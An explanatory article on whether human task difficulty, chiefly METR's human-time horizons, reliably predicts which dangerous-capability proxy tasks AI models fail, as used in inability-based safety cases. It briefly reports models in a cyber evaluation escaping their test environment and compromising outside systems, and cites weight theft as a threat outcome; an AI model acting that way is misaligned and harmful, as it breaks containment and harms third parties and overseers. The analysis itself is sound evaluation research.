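# Whether human task difficulty predicts which dangerous-capability tasks AI models fail

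## How can human difficulty be used to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could help cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or giving expert help with a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes use these evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. A pass shows fairly clearly that the model can do the task, but a failure is harder to interpret because evaluators seldom set the harmful task itself. They set a safer or easier task and, if the model fails, infer that it would also fail the harmful one. They often base this inference on how difficult the tasks are for humans. If a model cannot do what a competent programmer does in an hour, it seems reasonable to suppose that it cannot do what takes a team of specialists several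 months.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe evaluators starting from an unacceptable outcome, listing the strategies a person or an AI system could use to cause it, and designing tasks that track whether the model could carry those strategies out. In one example, the outcome is an AI system stealing the weights (the trained parameters) of a more powerful one. The strategy is to break into the laboratory's servers over the network, and the test is whether the model can spot weaknesses in a login system when given the relevant information. This is a proxy task, a safer or cheaper substitute for the real one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that ethics and security rule out most direct tests, and warns that results on proxies do not always predict results in the world.

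The same result can also mean different things depending on who uses the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that evaluators should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, since a novice and a state laboratory differ greatly in what they can already do.

A score on a proxy task means little without a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task under similar conditions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the institute's open-ended biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Without that baseline, a model that scored 40% in biology would look weak even though it had beaten the experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard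 for reporting such tests, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what qualifications and resources they had.

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe in some respect because it is not capable of causing a given harm, even with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues compare it to saying that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. Another robber might be in jail, or might not steal, and developers can likewise appeal to restrictions on a model or to its good behaviour. For some years they mostly did not need to, and Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers were relying primarily on inability. In early 2025 the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety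 might be about to break* that inability arguments would fail over the next year.

That prediction has held up well for offensive hacking. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested the first model to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. In July 2026, as Musheno recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. The argument is more plausible for biology, because turning a good answer into a weapon still requires materials and laboratory work.

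### From an easy failure to a dangerous task

Written out, the inference from human difficulty has four lines:

1. The model fails proxy task P.
2. P is easier for people than threat task T.
3. What is harder for people is also harder for models.
4. So the model would fail T.

The model's failure on P is a test result, and evaluators can get it wrong if their elicitation (the prompting, tools, software and training used to bring out a model's best performance) is poor. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Evaluators can reduce this error by putting more effort into the test.

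Evaluators can support the claim that people find P easier than T by timing people on P and asking experts about T. But this claim and a model's result on P imply nothing about how the model would do on T without the shared-order assumption, which is that models share the human order of difficulty. This is the only premise that evaluators cannot check for P and T, because to see whether a model that fails P also fails T, they would have to run T, and they built the proxy to avoid doing that.

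Evaluators can sometimes argue that a model lacks a capability without using human difficulty. If task T requires step P, a model that fails P will also fail T, however hard people find either. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) hold every proxy to this standard, and point out that the argument fails if there is a way around the proxy that evaluators did not foresee. They think evaluators might meet the standard for misuse by people if they know enough about the attackers. They see no clear way to meet it for AI systems acting on their own, since such systems may take routes that no human would.

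Failure on a task P that is merely easier than T is weaker evidence that a model cannot do T than failure on a component of T, because T may not require the skill that P tests. For example, P might be a short programming exercise and T a long intrusion that never calls for the skill in the exercise. Clymer and colleagues suggest using both component tasks and easier versions of tasks to show a "margin of safety". In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use difficulty by having developers rule out the easiest routes to harm and infer that the harder ones are unlikely to be a concern.

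The assumption that tasks harder for people are also harder for models has some basis. Hard tasks tend to have more steps and draw on more knowledge, which should make them harder for any solver. Even Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But the assumption can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

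### Three strengths of the shared-order assumption

Task i has difficulty h(i) for people, and a particular model passes it with probability p(i). The weakest version of the claim that human difficulty predicts model failure is that the mean of p(i) across tasks of a given human difficulty falls as that difficulty rises. A stronger version is that for most pairs of tasks with h(i) < h(j), the model does at least as well on the task easier for people, so p(i) ≥ p(j). The strongest version is that this holds for every such pair.

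In psychometrics, the science of mental testing, a test on which the strongest version holds for passes and failures is called a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman. Anyone who passes a question on it also passes every easier one, so someone who scores three out of five must have passed the three easiest. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) reproduces the example of an arithmetic test on which a correct subtraction predicts a correct addition. Failing the easier of two tasks and passing the harder is called an inversion, or a Guttman error in psychometrics.

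Real test-takers produce inversions, and Stochl, Jones and Croudace (2012), in *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses*, call the error-free scale unrealistic. The Mokken scale is a looser, probabilistic relative. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right has most likely answered the six easiest, but may not have. Testers measure how well the order holds with Loevinger's coefficient:

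H = 1 − (inversions observed ÷ inversions expected by chance)

An H of 1 means no inversions, and an H of 0 means as many as chance would produce. By convention, a scale is called strong if H is above 0.5, so a strong scale can still contain almost half as many inversions as chance would produce. That is acceptable for ranking patients or pupils, but worrying when a safety claim depends on the scale.

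Stochl and colleagues explain that when questions keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability, one can expect that order in any subgroup of the population as well. Language models are not a subgroup of the human population, so this does not extend to them. They could form a perfect Guttman scale among themselves, with each better model passing everything the weaker ones pass and more, even if their order of difficulty were nothing like the human one.

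Human difficulty can track model difficulty on average and still be wrong about which of two tasks a model finds harder. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models that handle images and text with children on six cognitive tasks. Across the six tasks, human and model difficulty rose together. Between the items within a task, the correlations were mostly positive but small, and in mental rotation the two-dimensional items were easier than the three-dimensional ones for people but harder for models. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, difficulty for AI agents broadly tracked difficulty for people, but 44.4% of the tasks that people find easy were hard for the agents.

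### Two models with the same score

An invented example makes the stakes easier to see. Five tasks run from easy to hard for people, and E is the threat task.

| Task | Human time | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | pass | pass |
| B | 20 minutes | pass | pass |
| C | 1 hour | pass | fail |
| D | 4 hours | fail | fail |
| E (threat task) | 16 hours | fail | pass |
| Score | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

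Model X's failures follow the human order exactly. Model Y fails C and D but passes E, which makes two inversions. Suppose the evaluators do not run E, as is normal. They see X pass three tasks out of four and Y pass two. Neither record contains an inversion, so both look like Guttman scales. The evaluators conclude that neither model can do E, and they are more confident about Y because it has already failed a task sixteen times shorter, even though Y is the model that can do E.

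The inability argument about E reaches a false conclusion even though both weaker versions of the assumption are true of Y. Y passes every task of 20 minutes or less and only a third of the longer ones, so on average its success rate falls as human time rises. In six pairs of tasks, Y passes one and fails the other, and in four of those pairs it passes the one that takes humans less time.

### What a claim about one task needs

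If a developer claims only that a model fails most day-long tasks of some kind, it is enough that tasks harder for humans also tend to be harder for the model, provided that the tasks come from the same pool as the tested ones. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. One can predict a similar score on further questions from that set, but the prediction does not extend to real attacks, because they do not come from the set.

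A claim that the model cannot do T is more demanding, because it depends on the single pair of P and T. If every pair keeps the human order, the conclusion follows. Otherwise it is only probable, and the share of all pairs that keep their order overstates that probability because it includes pairs in which the model passes both tasks. The relevant figure is how often a model that has failed the easier task passes the harder one.

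Suppose, for illustration, that the figure is 5%, so the inability claim for a single threat task has a one-in-twenty chance of being false. Clymer and colleagues offer 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a model that can do T has not yet caused a catastrophe, but other safeguards would have to reduce the risk a lot to get from one to the other. With twenty threat tasks and independent errors, the chance that the model can do at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real errors would not be independent, so the true chance could be much lower.

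Attackers, however, have good reason to search the tasks harder than P for one that the model happens to be good at, rather than choose at random. Average performance across those tasks is a poor guide to what they will find. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests testing proxies by requiring an R² above, for example, 0.25 on tasks outside the fitted sample. The same worry applies to this test, because a proxy could pass it and leave nearly three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

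A wide margin helps. Nobody seriously worries about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that judgment doesn't require a perfect Guttman scale. The further T lies beyond anything the model can do, and the more varied the proxies the model has failed, the less likely an inversion becomes. How quickly the likelihood falls is an empirical question.

### Measuring difficulty for people

The inference also requires evaluators to establish that P is easier than T for people. They can compare how long the tasks take people, what share of people succeed, or how many years of training the tasks call for. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, uses human time for its time horizon, which is the length, in human time, of tasks that a model has a fitted 50% chance of completing. Developers also use human time when they state a danger threshold in human hours. The UK AI Security Institute uses all three measures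 in one report: it grades cyber tasks from apprentice level (under a year of experience) to expert level (ten years or more), tracks the length of those tasks in expert hours, and compares biology answers with the scores of PhD holders.

These measures can rank the same tasks differently. Almost any careful adult can check two thousand invoices against a ledger, but it takes a day. Finding the mistake in a specialist's proof may take ten minutes, but only for the few people with ten years of training. The invoices are harder when difficulty is measured by time, and the proof is harder on the other two measures, so an evaluator who is free to choose the measure can rank either task as harder.

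People tend to succeed less often on tasks that take longer. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that the people METR timed succeeded on nearly all of the 4-second tasks and about half of the 1-hour ones. But METR (2026) leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. So if nine out of ten people gave up on a task and the tenth finished in half an hour, METR would record it as a half-hour task. METR adds that counting failures as evidence of longer tasks would raise the measured lengths, and that top engineers would be faster than the skilled professionals in its pool.

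Human difficulty is harder to measure for threat tasks, because no one can ethically time volunteers doing the real tasks. Even for its cyber test suite, the UK AI Security Institute relies on experts' estimates of how long each task would take. The human difficulty of T, which the comparison depends on, is therefore usually an informed guess.

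## How well does human time predict success on software tasks?

Software is a good test of the shared-order assumption because METR has timed hundreds of human attempts at the same tasks it gives to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon and measured it on 170 tasks for the leading models released between 2019 and 2025.

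The tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. Finding and fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a financial program run thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR itself wrote the 66 tasks that take under a minute, each a single step of a programmer's work, so that it could measure models too weak for longer tasks. The other 104 come mostly from HCAST, which is a varied set of software tasks, and from RE-Bench, whose seven machine-learning research tasks take eight hours each.

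### From human times to a horizon

METR's method has four steps.

1. Professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the time themselves for 21 tasks that had no human timings.
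2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. A program scores the attempts, and METR converts every score to a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which gives the model's chance of success at any human time.
4. METR reads the model's time horizon off the curve at 50%.

The formula for the curve is

success = logistic(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

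where t is the task's human time, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability, and it gives 50% when t equals h. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by e to the power β.

For a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, each doubling of human time cuts the odds of success by about 45%. The model's chance of success is logistic(0.6 × 3), or 86%, on a 15-minute task, which is three doublings shorter than two hours, and 14% on a 16-hour task, which is three doublings longer.

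| Human time | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |
| 60 hours | 5% |

A model that follows this METR curve exactly will still fail one in seven 15-minute tasks and pass one in seven 16-hour tasks. A single failure on a short task is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can complete a long one.

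An inability argument depends on the lowest success rates in the table. This model's chance of success does not fall to 5% until tasks take people 60 hours, or to 1% until they take about 400 hours, which is ten working weeks. METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so the curve beyond that point is extrapolated. More data would help, but METR estimates that measuring the horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time. Showing near-total failure would take about as many, because a model would have to fail all of about 300 varied tasks before an evaluator could say, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds less than 1% of the time.

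The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. In the example, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a model that sometimes completes a long task can be unreliable on much shorter ones. METR calculates both horizons from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement.

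Time horizon estimates are also sensitive to failures on trivial tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so they make the fitted curve shallower. When METR altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from the 12 hours METR had estimated in early 2026 to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. By contrast, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower reliability more than the easy ones raise it.

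### Why the horizon alone is not evidence

A model can have a long or short time horizon even if the tasks it finds hardest are not the ones that take humans longest. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, reproduced the upward trend in horizons from the models' overall accuracy alone, with the slope fixed at 0.7 and without regard to which tasks each model had passed.

This is because, with a fixed slope and equally weighted tasks, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number, regardless of which tasks the model passed. Models X and Y in the invented example above had the same score, so with a slope of 0.6 both get a horizon of about 2.3 hours, although only X followed the human order.

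Fitting a separate slope to each model would distinguish X from Y, since X's slope would be very steep and Y's shallow. But METR has too few tasks to measure individual slopes well. In March 2026 it found that one common slope for all models predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than a separate slope for each. The evidence for a shared order has to come from how steeply and consistently success falls as human time rises.

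### The dispute over R²

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models and compared it with the logarithm of human time. Average success fell by about seven percentage points with each doubling of human time. R² was 0.83, so human time accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks, a strong result for a measure that contains no information about what a task involves.

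*How to game the METR plot* objected that the line fitted well only for tasks under a minute, and that the longer tasks alone would give a very low R². A commenter reran the analysis without the 66 short tasks. R² dropped to 0.51, but the slope barely changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling. Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the tasks, weakened from −0.90 to −0.71.

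One of METR's researchers replied that a narrower range of task lengths lowers R² even when the relation is real. If every task took 47 minutes, models would still do better on some than on others, but human time could explain none of the difference and R² would be zero. METR had added the short tasks partly because they would raise R² if the trend was real and lower it if it was not.

The METR researcher is right about the statistics. R² compares the variation the line explains with the scatter around it, and cutting the range reduces the explained variation without changing the scatter. If the scatter stayed the same, a roughly fivefold fall in the variance of log human time would lower R² from 0.83 to 0.51. Removing 66 tasks from one end of a scale running from one second to 30 hours could plausibly cause a fall that large. The stable slope is also good evidence that the relation holds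 among tasks longer than a minute. Without it, one might suspect that the 0.83 came only from comparing single steps with whole projects, especially since Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates at the one-minute boundary.

For an inability argument, though, 0.51 is the more relevant figure. Failing to recognise a shell script would not show that a model cannot carry out a month-long intrusion. Useful proxy tasks take people minutes, hours or days, and over that range human time leaves about half of the variation in success rates unexplained. If human times and success rates were normally distributed, human time would put about a quarter of task pairs in the wrong order at a rank correlation of −0.71, compared with about one in seven at −0.90.

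Even 0.51 may overstate how well human time predicts a single model's success, which is what a safety claim is about. The figure describes success averaged over many models, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each one. The relation between human time and success may also not be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

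### Tasks of the same length

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore mostly reflects the mix of tasks. This weakens a claim that the model can't do a threat task of that length, because the task might be one it can do every time.

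Part of the difference comes from what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They scored the longer tasks on 16 features common in real work, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they improved over time at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. The models had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given.

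Real attacks tend to be messier than test tasks, so a time horizon measured on tidy tasks probably overstates how long an attack a model could manage. This supports arguments that use the horizon to show a model can't carry out an attack, but not arguments based on its failure at a short, messy proxy task, because the model might still succeed at a longer threat task with quick, clear feedback.

A task's subject also affects whether models succeed, and METR has few tasks of any given length for separating that effect from the effect of time. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of roughly one to four hours, but *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in that range. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes in March 2025, passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the six two- to four-hour tasks, most of which were hacking exercises. The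 critique suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If this guess is right, the model failed those tasks because of their subject, but METR's method of fitting a curve to task length counted the failures as an effect of length.

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks, which involve optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine, since the model is good at optimisation in general.

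Outside METR's own suite, task length has not always predicted whether models succeed. OpenAI found no correlation between price and model success on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, and METR has no explanation for the result. But clients may also pay more for urgency or a rare skill, so this is weaker evidence than timed attempts would be. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, and it accepts that this could bias the selection. If designers keep the long tasks that current models fail and drop the ones they pass, some of the correlation in METR's suite comes from how the tasks were selected.

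### Whose time?

How long a task takes a person also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared the maintainers of METR's own code with outside contractors on a small set of real issues from that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted but were lower than the maintainers' times predicted.

In the worked example, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 77% chance of success on a 30-minute task. If those 30 minutes are a maintainer's time, a contractor would need between two and a half and nine hours, and the model's predicted chance of success drops to between 45% and 21%. The same gap between experts and contractors can also reverse which of two tasks looks harder. A specialist may estimate that a threat task takes four hours because she knows the tools and the target, while contractors who have never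 seen the proxy task take ten hours. The proxy then looks harder than the threat task, although the specialist might have finished the proxy in one hour.

Even within METR's pool, the human times are noisy. Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 succeeded. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual successful attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Errors of that size hardly affect the overall trend, because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, but they matter when an evaluator compares two particular tasks. If one person has completed a proxy task in an hour and an expert estimates four hours for the threat task, METR's figures imply about a one-in-seven chance that the proxy task actually takes longer, assuming independent errors.

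Random errors in measuring human time also make its relation with model success look weaker than it is, so better timing would probably raise R². But it would not remove all of the scatter, and METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked out how much this uncertainty affects the horizons. METR treats each human time as exact. The reanalysis, which the pseudonymous author published on 29 November 2026, instead allowed for failed attempts, for tasks with only a few timings and for tasks that no human completed. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable:

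- Their confidence intervals widened by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies every human time by 2.3 leaves the tasks in the same order, so it does not affect the shared-order assumption within METR's suite. It matters when a developer compares a horizon with a danger threshold in human hours, or with a threat task whose length comes from a different group of experts. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also change.

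Correcting for noise has the opposite effect from correcting for failed attempts, because the longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates. METR calculates that this correction could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

Horizon estimates have become less certain as models have approached the longest tasks in the suite. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer could not have used that measurement to show that the model was below a danger threshold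 of 40 human hours.

In May 2026 METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Strong models are more likely to fail longer tasks, but those tasks are also harder to time. Cotra notes that the long tasks in the earlier suite were already the most likely to have a guessed human time.

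## How often does a model fail a task that is easier for people and pass a harder one?

A time horizon summarises a model's results on hundreds of tasks, but a single inversion, where the model fails the proxy task and passes the harder threat task, defeats an inability argument. So it matters how common inversions are, and how quickly they become rarer as the gap between how long the two tasks take people widens.

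While studying messy tasks, Kwa and colleagues at METR found a case where a model did better on the harder version of a task. The task was to search a folder of documents for one fact. They made it harder by giving the files and folders meaningless names and saying less about which document to look for. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% of runs to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file's title was "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely and found the answer more often.

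METR did only about a hundred runs across the two versions, so the rise from 34% to 50% could be chance. But with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, the extra human time should have cut o1's success rate to about 21%, and the runs showed no such drop.

Whether a pair of tasks counts as an inversion can also depend on whose completion times the evaluator uses. One issue from METR's own code asked for simple comments in ten files. It was the easiest issue for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes, but three models failed it in every one of about 30 runs. One of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got full marks in all five of its runs on another issue that took maintainers five minutes. Contractors took 93 minutes to add the comments and 69 minutes to complete a slight variant of the other issue, so by their times the model failed the longer task and the pair is not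 an inversion.

### Estimating difficulty from passes and failures

To count inversions across a whole test suite, researchers need a measure of how hard each task is for models. Item response theory, a family of methods from psychometrics, estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, using only the record of passes and failures. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success is

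success = logistic(a − d)

where a is the test-taker's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most likely. A task that only the strongest models pass gets a high d, and a model that passes such tasks gets a high a.

METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of d. Kwa and colleagues chose this partly because it gives a horizon in hours instead of an abstract score. But the formula also makes the shared-order assumption, since it treats a two-hour task as harder than a one-hour task however models perform on them. Researchers can test that assumption by estimating d from the models' results. In March 2026 METR listed separate estimates of how hard tasks are for models among the changes it had not yet made. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*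 reanalysed the data using item response theory, mainly to study how fast horizons are growing.

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian applied the method to METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. They gave each task a model difficulty with three parts:

d = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task remainder

Here t is the task's human time and f is a smooth curve that can bend but never falls. All tasks in a family share the family effect, which captures whatever makes that kind of task unusually easy or hard for models. The remainder is specific to each task. Nguyen and Fithian's version did better than METR's single-slope curve on all 12 of their accuracy measures when tested on families left out of the fit. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

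Those models gained most because tasks barely get harder for models, on average, as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

How the tasks were timed may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This adds to the human time without making the task much harder for a model.

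Outside the flat stretch, the curve is close to a straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian conclude that human time predicts model difficulty well across the whole suite. They judge this against a line with an R² of 0.5, which means human time explains half the variation in difficulty. By that standard, human time can be a good predictor and still put many pairs of tasks in the wrong order.

They also found that METR's published horizons, once rescaled, match their estimates of the models' abilities almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own method do. A METR horizon is therefore much like a general ability score expressed in units of time, which fits the earlier finding that overall accuracy alone reproduces the trend.

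Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the curve stays straight beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite ended. Another flat stretch there would be a more serious problem for safety claims than the one below half an hour, because a model that could only just complete 30-hour tasks might also complete many month-long ones.

### From a correlation to reversed pairs

A pair of tasks is reversed if the one that is easier for people is harder for models. Suppose that log human time and model difficulty follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The share of reversed pairs, among pairs picked at random, is then

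share = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

This gives a reversed share of half of all pairs when r is 0 and none when r is 1. For METR's suite, it gives about one pair in seven at an R² of 0.83 and one in four at 0.51. Nguyen and Fithian's standard for a good predictor, an R² of 0.5, also corresponds to one reversed pair in four.

As with R², averaging over many models probably makes these shares too low for any single model, while errors in the human times make them too high.

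A pair picked at random is also a poor stand-in for a proxy and a threat task, because it often contains two tasks of similar length. Evaluators can pick a proxy that is far shorter than the threat task. For pairs that are g doublings apart in human time, the share becomes

share = Φ(−g × r ÷ (σ × √(2 × (1 − r²))))

where σ is the standard deviation of log₂ human time and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 30 hours, σ would be about three doublings. With an R² of 0.51, the shares are then as follows.

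| Human time of the longer task | Share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|
| 2 times the shorter one | 40% |
| 4 times | 32% |
| 8 times | 24% |
| 16 times | 17% |
| 64 times | 7% |
| 512 times | 1.5% |

If a proxy task takes people 15 minutes and a threat task takes them an hour, the threat task is easier for models almost a third of the time. The share falls to 7% for a 16-hour threat task and to 1.5% for one of 128 hours, or about three working weeks. These figures assume a straight-line relationship between human time and model difficulty, and they are wrong where the relationship is curved. For example, a 30-minute task takes people 15 times as long as a 2-minute task, which suggests that the longer task is easier for models in about 17% of such pairs, but on Nguyen and Fithian's curve the share is close to half.

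Wide margins are also hard to get, because a proxy must be difficult enough for the model to fail it. When a strong model fails a task that takes people a minute, the failure may be an occasional slip, which is almost no evidence about whether the model would fail a task that takes people weeks. METR tried a version of its curve that caps every model's success rate at 99.5% on any task, partly because research on human reliability finds that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100.

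### What a failed proxy adds

When the task that is easier for people is harder for models, a model is likely to fail it and pass the other task only if the model's ability lies between the two difficulties. Much stronger models usually pass both tasks, and much weaker ones usually fail both. The evaluator still needs to know how likely a model that has failed the proxy is to pass the threat task.

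Under Nguyen and Fithian's equation, if evaluators already know a model's ability from many other tasks, and the proxy and the threat task belong to different families, failing the proxy does not change the model's predicted chance of success on the threat task. The proxy may have been unusually hard for models, but the family effects and remainders of the two tasks are independent, so this does not make the threat task any more likely to be unusually hard. The chance of success on the threat task is what the model's curve gives for a task of that length. For the model with a two-hour horizon in the earlier example, it is 14% on a 16-hour task, whether the model has failed a 5-minute task, a one-hour task or neither.

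In practice, evaluators can learn something from a failure on a proxy task. If they have run only a few tasks, the failure lowers their estimate of the model's general ability. If the proxy and the threat task come from the same family, it suggests that the whole family is hard for models. Skills can also extend across families, which the equation ignores. But once evaluators have a good estimate of a model's general ability, a failure on one easy, unrelated task should barely change their estimate of its chance of passing the threat task.

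Running the proxy again doesn't help much either. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often all of one model's runs at one task had the same result. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates from METR's single-slope curve, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so for most tasks a model either succeeds every time or fails every time. Eight failures in a row are good evidence that the model can't do the proxy with the tools it had, but they are little more informative than one failure about its general ability. Nguyen and Fithian's method therefore gives less weight to repeated runs. Evaluators would learn more by testing the model on more proxies from different families.

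This also changes what a 14% chance of success means for an attacker. If every run were independent, eight attempts at a 16-hour task would produce at least one success about 70% of the time (1 − 0.86⁸ ≈ 0.70). If the model instead always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest, the chance would stay at 14% after eight attempts, but an attacker who chose a task that worked could rely on the model every time. The 83% figure implies that the truth is somewhere between these extremes.

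### An order that models share with each other

Models tend to pass the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that the average correlation between two models' success rates across tasks is about 0.73. Much of this is expected, because nearly every model does well on tasks that take people a few seconds and worse on tasks that take several hours. To remove the effect of task length, the researchers calculated the difference between each model's success rate on a task and the rate predicted from its time horizon and the task's human completion time. The average correlation between models in these differences was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for the raw success rates in the same analysis.

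When one model does better on a task than the time people need for it would predict, other models tend to as well. Some of the error in these predictions therefore comes from tasks being consistently easier or harder for models than for people. METR says this correlation makes its comparisons between models somewhat more certain than its estimates of each model's time horizon.

For inability arguments, a shared order makes inversions partly predictable. An evaluator who knows which kinds of long task were easy for earlier models has some warning of which ones the next model may pass. A shared order also means that errors will tend to occur together. If several developers rely on the same proxy and it is harder for models than the threat task, their safety claims could all fail at about the same time.

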